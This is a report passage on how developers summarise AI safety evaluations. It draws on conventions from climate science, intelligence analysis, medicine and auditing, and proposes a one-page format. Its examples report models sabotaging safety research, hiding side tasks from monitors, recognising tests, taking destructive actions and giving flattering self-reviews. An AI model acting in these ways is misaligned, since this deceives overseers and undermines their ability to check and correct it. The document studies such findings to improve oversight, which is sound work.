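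Accounts that listed more separate items tended to miss less, but longer accounts did not clearly do better. The most reliable way to avoid omissions was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest one, version 3.0. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written accounts did not clearly identify two of them.

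California's SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and the EU Code requires a list of changes that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with general statements. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction.

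Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, with an itemized list of changes across four versions published between December 2025 and July 2026. It has removed the first three versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check this against the earlier text.

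## Which conventions from other fields keep uncertainty visible?

The laws on AI reporting require summaries but let writers choose how to word an uncertain result. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts, medical researchers and auditors work under rules that restrict this choice, and researchers have tested some of these rules on readers.

### Words with fixed probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, condenses thousands of pages of climate research into short summaries for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains its rules for calibrated language, in which terms such as "likely" have published numerical meanings.

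IPCC authors use two scales. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, and "very likely" means 90–100%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how far to trust a finding, given the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Authors must also write a "traceable account" in the full report, explaining how they reached each key finding.

A paragraph in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on the physical science of climate change uses both scales. The IPCC calls the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north "very likely to weaken over the 21st century". It has high confidence in the decline, low confidence in its size, and medium confidence that the currents won't collapse abruptly before 2100. These separate ratings show which parts of the finding are firm. The paragraph ends with the numbers of the chapter sections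 it summarizes, so readers can check it against the evidence.

Readers often misunderstand the words the IPCC uses for probability. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 people read sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. Their estimates tended to be too close to 50%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

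Some participants could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, but this helped only a little. Others saw the official range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With the numbers in the sentence, 41% of best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 53% without them. The median reading of "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%, was 17% with the numbers and 33% without.

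The team then ran a similar experiment in 24 countries, published as *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports results from almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers brought their readings closer to the official meanings. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings.

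The IPCC's scale itself may cause some of the confusion. "Likely" officially includes everything that "very likely" covers, which few people would guess. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) based a different scale on how people ordinarily use the words. Budescu reports that Australian and British readers' interpretations matched the new scale about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

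Organizations also define the same words differently. The table compares the IPCC's scale with the scales in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
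| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an American or British analyst but "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. A summary that uses such a word without a range leaves readers to guess which scale, if any, the writer had in mind.

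British analysts use words instead of figures such as 55% because figures could make their judgements look too precise. A range such as "likely (55–75%)" mostly answers this concern because it doesn't imply much precision. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a made-up intelligence assessment that used a NATO scale. They understood it better when it gave ranges, with or without the words. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety scientists, describes the research as unanimous in criticizing probability words without numbers.

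### Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

Besides prescribing vocabulary, the US intelligence standard ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, and explain how a judgement would change if an assumption proved wrong. They should also say whether the judgement differs from earlier ones and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change their minds.

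ICD 203 also forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A 2019 paper, which ODNI later released, gives an invented example of the correct form: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment" (National Intelligence University, 2024). The analyst then gives the reasons. If the analyst instead wrote "we are highly confident that an invasion is likely", a hurried reader might remember an invasion as highly likely.

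Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 scale on 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. Participants read eight lines from real US intelligence reports, including one stating that the situation in Afghanistan "will very likely continue to deteriorate". For each line, they gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors meant. The researchers then measured how well each answer matched the official range:

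overlap = range shared by both / total range covered by either

If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%.

| How participants could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% |
| By moving the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% |

In the experiment, fewer than half of the people given a link to the definitions clicked it. Readers of a system card might also skip definitions in an appendix, so developers need to define each term in the sentence that uses it. However, the experiment measured how people read single lines, not whether they made better decisions.

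Wintle and colleagues also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Analysts resisted at first, partly because numbers might look like scientific measurements. They grew used to the scores, and the head of the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgements.

Confidence levels have worked less well than probability words. The National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about what "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence should depend on. Senior officials' complaints about sentences that mixed confidence with likelihood led to the rule separating the two, but confusion among analysts continued after 2015.

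Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue in *Analytic Confidence* that the term "confidence" covers at least three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Suppose an analyst with excellent sources puts the chance that a ceasefire will hold at 60%, but expects to revise the figure after a meeting tomorrow. The evidence is reliable but the estimate is unstable, so neither "high confidence" nor "low confidence" describes it well.

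The British system partly solves this problem by having analysts give a confidence rating together with a statement of what remains uncertain, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what could increase their confidence. A summary of an AI evaluation could follow the same pattern: "We have low confidence in this result because we tested only 40 conversations. Testing 400 could increase our confidence."

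### The main result in the abstract

CONSORT for Abstracts, a checklist published in 2008, lists what the abstract of a randomized trial should contain. The items include the primary outcome, the result for each group, the size of the difference and its precision, important harms, and the trial's registration and funding.

The abstract of a trial of hydroxychloroquine for patients in hospital with Covid-19 has the required form. Within 28 days, 27.0% of patients who received the drug had died, compared with 25.0% of those who received usual care. The ratio of the death rates was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23. The difference isn't statistically significant, but readers can also see that the interval extends from a 3% reduction in the death rate to a 23% increase.

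*Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues) tested whether the checklist changed what authors wrote. It examined 955 abstracts published between 2006 and 2009 in five leading medical journals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* did not mention the checklist in their instructions to authors. The *BMJ* mentioned it but had no policy for enforcing it. Editors at *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* actively applied it.

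The researchers counted how many of nine often-neglected items each abstract included, then extended the pre-2008 trend to estimate what the count would have been without the checklist. Nearly two years after the checklist was published, abstracts in the two enforcing journals included an average of 5.4 of the nine items, about 53% more than expected. The other three journals showed no such improvement. EASE's *Editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines* (2013), a note from an association of science editors, concludes that merely circulating the guidelines was "generally ineffective".

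Only two journals enforced the checklist, and they were not randomly assigned to do so. But the other three faced the same general trends in publishing, so enforcement is the most plausible explanation. Even with enforcement, there was room for improvement. *Reporting quality of randomised controlled trial abstracts* examined up to 100 abstracts published between 2011 and 2014 in each of the same five journals, and still called for authors, reviewers and editors to check adherence diligently.

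Counting items shows whether an abstract is complete, but not whether its conclusion is fair. Shinohara's experiment with Japanese doctors suggested that completeness may still protect readers from an overstated conclusion.

### One row for each outcome

GRADE is a system for rating medical evidence, and its summary-of-findings table is a standard part of reviews by the Cochrane network. Reviewers choose up to about seven outcomes that matter to patients, including harms, and give each its own row. The row shows how many people in 1,000 would have the outcome with and without the treatment, a confidence interval, the number of studies and participants, and a certainty rating of high, moderate, low or very low.

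Evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of "high". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, address a somewhat different question, or give conflicting or imprecise results, or if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. They explain each reduction in a footnote. Each outcome has its own row, so a bad result stays visible instead of being averaged away, as it can be in an AI summary that calls a model "on par" with its predecessor overall.

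GRADE also recommends wording to match each rating. A treatment "probably" has an effect when certainty is moderate, and "may" have one when certainty is low. In its 2023 review of ways to slow respiratory viruses, Cochrane wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to flu-like and Covid-like illness. The risk ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.09. If 160 in 1,000 people would fall ill without masks, that corresponds to 152 with them, with an interval from 134 to 174.

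Many commentators took the Cochrane review as proof that masks don't work. Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called this reading inaccurate and misleading, said the results were inconclusive, and apologized for wording in the plain-language summary that was open to misinterpretation. The studies tested programmes that encouraged people to wear masks, and many participants did not wear them consistently. Most people heard only a version of the summary's sentence, without the numbers in the row that showed the uncertainty well.

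Summary-of-findings tables help people who read them. Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman (2010) randomly assigned 33 people at a Cochrane meeting to receive a review with or without one, then asked two questions about the results. With the table, 93% answered the first correctly and 87% the second, compared with 44% and 11% without it. Finding the key information took an average of 90 seconds with the table and four minutes without it.

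The effect was large, but there were few participants, and they were already familiar with such reviews. Alonso Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2016) later ran a larger trial comparing the standard table with a redesigned one, and people understood several kinds of information better with the new design. A developer that adopted such a table would therefore need to test the layout on directors or officials.

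### The auditor's four opinions

Investors can't check a company's accounts themselves, so they rely on an outside auditor. International standards allow the auditor only four kinds of opinion. An unqualified opinion states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position, or uses an equivalent phrase. The other three depend on what went wrong and how far the problem spreads:

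| Problem | Serious but limited | Serious and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

An auditor can accept the accounts "except for" a named problem (a qualified opinion), reject them (an adverse opinion), or decline to give any opinion (a disclaimer). Auditing standards separate "we found a serious problem" from "we couldn't tell", a distinction that the phrase "no evidence of" can blur. An AI evaluator that declines to assess a model because the model seems to recognize the tests is in effect issuing a disclaimer.

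The fixed forms also make bad news hard to miss. An investor who sees "except for" knows something is wrong before learning what it is. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams (2010) found that share prices fell when auditors expressed doubt that a company could stay in business. That warning is separate from the four opinions, but it also uses standard language that investors recognize.

Almost every large listed company receives an unqualified audit opinion. US regulators generally don't accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so companies correct the problem first. This improves the accounts, but the drawback is that the opinion doesn't distinguish a company that passed easily from one that barely passed.

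Regulators responded by requiring auditors to describe the hardest parts of each audit. Britain introduced a version of this rule in 2013, international standards followed for accounts from the end of 2016, and US rules took effect from 2019. Auditors must explain why each of these items, called "key audit matters" outside the US, was difficult and how they addressed it. In an early British example, KPMG went further than the rule required and described some of the profit estimates in Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts as "mildly cautious". This showed readers where the estimates fell within the acceptable range.

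Investors seem to make little use of these descriptions. Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) found no significant change in how the British stock market reacted to annual reports after the reform. Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson (2023) suggest this is because companies had already disclosed most of the risks elsewhere. An outsider's list of difficult judgements might be more informative for an AI evaluation, because developers face fewer disclosure rules than listed companies.

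In experiments, auditors' descriptions of uncertainties affect readers. Brant Christensen, Steven Glover and Christopher Wolfe (2014) found that non-professional investors were more likely to stop considering an investment after reading one. Louis-Philippe Sirois, Jean Bédard and Palash Bera (2018) tracked eye movements and found that readers looked sooner at the parts of the accounts the auditor had mentioned but paid less attention to the rest. Highlighting some uncertainties can therefore make readers less likely to notice others.

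### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers may leave out doubts because they fear losing readers' trust. One scientist quoted in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) complained that uncertainty statements had "undermined the findings" for the public and the media, and that people used them to dismiss IPCC reports altogether.

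Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a range, and others saw the number with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in words, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly. Most of the loss came from the verbal statements, while ranges had little effect. One possible reason is that a range limits how large an error readers imagine, whereas "there is some uncertainty" lets them imagine an error of any size. John Kerr and colleagues (2023) reported a larger experiment with participants in many countries, and numerical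 ranges again did little harm to trust.

Readers may react worse to some kinds of uncertainty than to others. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on science communication and found that error ranges generally had neutral or positive effects, while reports of disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that Americans trusted climate scientists more when a forecast of sea level rise included a best and worst case. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storms made the full effects impossible to predict.

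This research is encouraging for numerical results, such as a misbehaviour rate with a confidence interval. It is less relevant to admitting that a model may have recognized the test, a problem nobody can put a range on. The participants were also members of the public reading about statistics, not officials deciding whether a product was safe. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, from the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit, says that openness doesn't undermine trust, but warns that decision makers can "react adversely" to uncertainty and lose confidence in the analysis.

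A loss of trust is also sometimes appropriate. If a developer tested a safeguard on only a few people, readers should trust the result less, and a summary that keeps their trust by hiding the sample size misleads them.

### How the conventions fail

Writers can follow any of these rules and still produce uninformative caveats. ICD 203 warns analysts against "boilerplate language" when they explain why a judgement has changed. A simple check is whether a caveat would fit in another report. "Our evaluations have limitations" could appear in any system card, so it is less useful than a specific caveat such as "we tested only coding tasks, and most customers will use the model for email."

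Confidence labels can also make an empty statement look rigorous. A developer could write "advanced models may sometimes behave unexpectedly (high confidence)" and be right whatever happened. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors not to make findings so general "that they lose substantive meaning".

Box-ticking is harder to spot because the required information is present. The breast cancer abstract from the SPIIN trial, for example, gave the full confidence interval beside an overstated conclusion. Financial audits have the same weakness. Arthur Andersen's reports on Enron followed the correct form but wrongly gave unqualified opinions in the years before the company collapsed in 2001. A checklist for AI summaries could ensure that a summary mentions a regression, but someone would still have to judge whether it described the regression fairly.

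Scales fail when writers apply them differently. Kause and colleagues asked IPCC authors to give probability ranges for terms from their own guidance. For "likely" with high confidence, half of the authors' ranges fell within the official one, but with medium confidence only 18% did, although the official range is the same in both cases. The authors' ranges became wider and moved towards 50% when confidence was lower, which suggests that even experts mix the likelihood and confidence scales.

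Use of the guidance also varied by discipline. About 81% of the physical scientists said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers and social scientists. These figures are rough because many researchers did not respond and some groups were small. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the IPCC had not updated the guidance since 2010 despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

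The National Intelligence University observed that most intelligence reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. Analysts rarely have to defend the middle rating, but if almost every report receives it, readers can't use it to tell strong judgements from weak ones.

Written criteria reduce these inconsistencies but don't remove them. Reem Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked raters, many of them members of the GRADE working group, to judge the quality of medical evidence first by overall impression and then with the GRADE criteria. Agreement between individual raters was about 0.3 without the criteria and about 0.7 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging two people's ratings made them more reliable still.

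## How could a summary of AI safety results be written and checked?

AI researchers have proposed their own reporting standards, including STREAM, the checklist used in Reed and colleagues' audit. These standards mostly apply to the full report, so a developer could follow one closely and still begin the report with a misleading summary.

### What the existing proposals ask for

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists what readers need to know about an evaluation besides its scores. Evaluators should justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also explain who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

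The list includes an executive summary, which Staufer and colleagues describe as covering the process and result for non-technical readers. Such a summary could still leave out a serious regression.

The team scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much they disclosed about each part of the list, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. The lowest score, 0.15, was for how the developer chose and paid the evaluators, which only three reports covered, all in little detail. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that said nobody had reviewed it and explained why would get full marks for review.

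*Evaluation Cards* covers individual results rather than whole reports. Its public database links each score to the exact test, subset of questions and scoring rule used to produce it. The database has one view for researchers and another for policymakers, and the policymaker view is in effect a summary that the developer didn't write.

In June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety tests. Of the entries, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and the documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time, so a writer could often pick the more flattering published figure. A developer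 may have published a missing detail somewhere the database doesn't collect it, so an empty field doesn't prove secrecy.

The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, shows which information is missing alongside what it has, on the principle that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information". A one-page summary could do the same by keeping every heading and writing "not tested" under those where no test was done.

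The third proposal covers planning a test. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to settle their goals, design and analysis, and then preregister the plan, which means filing it before they run the evaluation. Evaluators may change the plan later if they record and justify the change. *PREP-Eval* criticizes recent system cards for giving little information about why the developer chose its tests and whether it ran others that it didn't report. Two of the paper's ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office.

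PREP-Eval explains how to conduct and document evaluations, not how to summarize them. It would still help summaries more than the other two proposals, because readers could check a summary against the evaluation's public, preregistered plan, much as medical coders check a trial's summary against its primary outcome.

Preregistration is still rare. A proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek charitable funding, reports that *Evaluation Cards* found preregistration information for none of its 635 benchmarks. The applicant is building a preregistration tool, so has a stake in the figure.

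*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can commit to tests before a model exists. The team first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with a rule for which future models would be eligible. They then tested the six eligible models that came out afterwards under the registered plan.

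A developer, however, can test its own model long before release. Anthropic explains in its June card that it takes "snapshots" of a model at various points during training. Staff who have tested an earlier snapshot may know roughly how the final model will score, so a plan is a real commitment only if the company files it before testing any version. An easier option is to treat the previous model's summary as the plan. The developer would then have to include each test from the old summary in the new one or explain why it dropped that test.

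### A format for one page

The format below combines these proposals with conventions from medicine, intelligence analysis and auditing. No developer or standards body has published it, and nobody has tested it on readers. The example entries describe an invented model, X2, and its predecessor, X1.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and answer | May X2 do research tasks without a person approving each step? Yes, except for safety research. |
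| Main tests, fixed on 3 March before anyone tested X2 | Sabotage in ordinary tasks; continuing sabotage that appears in X2's own record; hiding a side task from our monitor. |
| Results, with 95% intervals | Ordinary tasks: 0 of 100 for both models (at most about 3%). Continuing: X2 28 of 200, or 14% (10–20%); X1 4 of 200, or 2% (1–5%). Hiding: X2 10 of 200, or 5% (3–9%); X1 12 of 200, or 6% (3–10%). |
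| All changes of 5 points or more | Of 40 tests, two got worse: continuing sabotage (up 12 points) and refusing malicious requests (down 7). Three improved (page 12). |
| What the tests could not have detected | Sabotage in fewer than about 3% of ordinary tasks; behaviour that X2 shows only when it believes nobody is testing it. |
| Outside evaluator's conclusion | "We saw no sabotage in ordinary tasks. We had ten days and could not inspect the training data." |
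| Dissent | Two of nine internal reviewers wanted 3,000 ordinary tasks before approval. |
| What would change the answer | One confirmed case of sabotage in real work, or a rate above 10% for hiding side tasks. |

The reader's decision comes first because the writer needs to know it to judge which results matter. Anthropic's omission of the web-browsing result in June, for instance, mattered mainly to companies that let the model browse on release day. The answer takes one of four forms, adapted from auditors' opinions: yes, yes with a named exception, no, or "we can't tell".

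Choosing the main tests before any results come in stops the writer from presenting whichever test went well as the main one. The plan's date matters as much as its list of tests, because a plan filed after the first results doesn't prevent this.

If a developer must report every regression above a size set in advance, the writer can't choose which large regressions to leave out. Under a 5-percentage-point threshold, Anthropic would have had to report in its June summary that attacks on Mythos 5 during web browsing succeeded 6.5% of the time, up from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The same rule would not have covered the increase in destructive actions, because Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions. Rare but severe behaviour needs a smaller threshold, which the developer should also set in advance. The rule has to cover improvements too, because a summary that listed only regressions would make the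 results look worse than they are.

Counts and rates let readers make their own comparisons, while a writer who gives only "seven times as likely" or only "12 points higher" chooses the comparison for them. Confidence intervals show which differences chance could explain, and a statement of what the tests could not have detected helps readers judge how much to rely on a result that shows no problems.

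Quoting an outside evaluator preserves doubts that a paraphrase can lose. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. If a company reported this as "consistent with our determination", as Anthropic did with METR's findings on two earlier models, readers would not learn that the evaluator was uncertain. As with Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit METR's text for the card, but METR approved the final version. For a one-page summary, the evaluator should also choose which sentence to quote.

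A record of dissent shows whether the experts agreed, which a verdict alone does not. For example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with a review by two colleagues and another by METR. METR has also disclosed disagreement within its own team. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who studied Anthropic's research in October 2026 concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR added that the team wasn't unanimous and that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. A director learns much more from the estimate with these caveats than from the estimate alone.

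The last item makes it harder for a company to reinterpret a bad result after seeing it. The reports that Reed and colleagues audited had no such statement, and the EU Code of Practice requires a similar statement only in the version for the regulator.

### The arithmetic behind the entries

Statisticians call the 3/*n* limit for *n* runs with no failures the "rule of three". If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* is 3% and smaller for higher rates. So after 100 clean runs, the testers can rule out rates above about 3%, but not 1% or 2%.

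The rule assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers ran ten scenarios ten times each, and the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, they would have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 26%. A summary should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

When a test does record some misbehaviour, the Wilson method gives a reasonable interval even for small counts. If *p* is now the observed rate, the 95% interval is:

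(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For X2, with 28 cases in 200 runs, the interval runs from 9.9% to 19.5%. For X1, with 4 cases in 200, it runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The difference between the models is 12 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 18, so chance is a poor explanation for it. (The simplest textbook formula would give an interval of exactly 0% to 0% for a test with no cases, which is why a summary should name its method.)

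The same test is much worse at revealing small changes. Suppose X1's true rate is 2% and the testers run each model 200 times. If X2's true rate is 8%, they have about a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant rise. If X2's rate is 4%, the chance is only about one in five, so the developer would usually report "no significant increase" even though the rate had doubled.

With these figures, a writer can replace a vague sentence with an informative one. An invented draft might read:

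> X2's alignment is broadly comparable to X1's, though it was somewhat more likely to continue earlier misbehaviour in artificial settings.

The illustrative rewrite is about twice as long:

> When given 200 records in which it appeared to have begun sabotaging safety research, X2 continued the sabotage 14% of the time (95% interval 10–20%), compared with 2% for X1 (1–5%). Neither model sabotaged any of 100 ordinary tasks, which rules out sabotage rates above about 3% on such tasks.

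The UK AI Security Institute reported the 14% and 2% rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, respectively. The sample sizes are invented. The rewrite includes the worrying result and the main reason not to exaggerate it, so "somewhat" and "comparable" are unnecessary.

### Outside reviewers

A developer could fill in every line of this page and still describe a result unfairly, so someone else has to compare the page with the evidence. METR's reviews of risk reports are the best precedent. Its *Updates* page lists five between October 2025 and November 2026, all of reports by Anthropic.

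One of them caught a misleading sentence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

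METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called this inaccurate. Five employees had initially given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR proposed reporting that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

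METR's version also makes it easier to see a weakness in the survey that the word "none" obscured. The lowest answer offered was "below 50%", so employees who put the chance at 45% and at zero would have ticked the same box. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them.

Despite these problems, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict that the risk was very low. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the lack of any public report of the model automating research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, and wrote an updated review on that assumption.

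Anthropic disclosed the missing answer to METR in private correspondence, so no reader of the published report could have found it. Access also mattered for the August risk report, which had a public and a private version. Brinsa writes that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, the company considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

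Anthropic's public statement that research was moving "less than two" times as fast was defensible, because its central estimate was just below two and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

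Not every METR review finds fault. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

The developer's control over publication limits what these reviews can achieve. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, and Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that it had the same right over their October review. Anthropic redacted nothing in either, and neither review's conclusions changed while Anthropic was checking it. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it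 implies.

The five reviews also deal with the arguments in risk reports, which takes weeks. Checking a single page is a smaller job. An evaluator who already knew the full results could state in writing whether someone who read only that page would change their mind after reading the rest.

### Software that looks for spin

Automatic tools could check far more summaries than people can, but the published ones do only part of the checking. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, built a system to help detect outcome switching, in which researchers name one primary outcome and then report a different one. The system classifies pairs of outcomes as matching or not. For example, "depression" matches "scores on a depression scale", but "pain and range of motion" doesn't match "pain".

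The best version combined three small open models by majority vote and was right about 90% of the time on 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have scored nearly 79%, because that share of the pairs didn't match. An older type of language model, trained specifically for this task, did better on a similar set of pairs. More than half of the models' explanations of their answers were useful, but about one in ten contained invented information.

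The system's errors would matter more in practice than in the test. Judging by its published scores, it caught about 93% of the mismatches but wrongly flagged about 21% of the true matches. If a developer reported 100 results and ten differed from its plan, a system with the same error rates would catch nine of the ten and raise about 19 false alarms, so a person would still have to check every flag.

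Much larger models would probably make fewer mistakes. But this kind of check needs a list of planned outcomes, and most AI evaluations don't have one. It also detects only one type of spin. It would not have flagged "roughly comparable" in Anthropic's June summary, because that phrase didn't replace one named test with another.

### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft alignment assessment for its June card and published about two pages on the result. It thought the review was "slightly warmer" than merited. Anthropic used the method again in its August risk report, in a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

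Publishing such a review is better than keeping it private, and admitting that it was too favorable is better still. But being too favorable is the worst fault in a reviewer, whose job is to raise objections. A Claude model is also made by the company whose work it is reviewing.

The scope of the June review was a bigger problem. Claude saw the alignment section, which included the UK institute's sabotage finding, but not the executive summary, which left the finding out. Without the summary, even a harsh reviewer would have missed the omission.

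A language model would be more useful if given a narrower task. The developer, or anyone else once the card is public, could give a model the whole document and ask it to list every regression above the stated size, with the page number and the sentence in the summary that reports it. The model would leave the sentence blank for any regression the summary left out. A person could check this list line by line, which is impossible with a general opinion about fairness. The task also relies less on the model's judgement, which Yun and colleagues found spin could influence even when a model had detected it. Using a model from a different developer would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

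### Objections

Developers may object that the format takes up too much space. The table has only about 200 words, but it covers just one decision, and a system card usually supports several. Separate pages on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, automated research and misalignment would total about 800 words, about as long as the whole executive summary of Anthropic's June card. That summary also covers the model's welfare and general abilities, which a developer could move elsewhere to make room.

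A more serious concern is that a company could game the summary by naming easy tests as its main ones, setting the threshold for a regression just above the changes it expects, or splitting one bad result into several small ones. Carrying over the tests and thresholds from the previous summary would make all three harder, because any change would be visible, but it wouldn't stop a company from training its model to do well on the listed tests. To address that, an outside evaluator could choose an additional main test and reveal it to the company only after training had ended.

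Some results are dangerous to publish, but a summary rarely needs the dangerous part. For example, publishing the questions a model was asked about nerve agents might help someone make one, but reporting that the model answered 40% of them wouldn't. If a jailbreak still works, the developer can keep the entry for that result in the summary, say that it is withholding the result until it has fixed the problem, and give a date. It should also state whether the conclusion depends on what it withheld, as METR does when Anthropic redacts its reviews.

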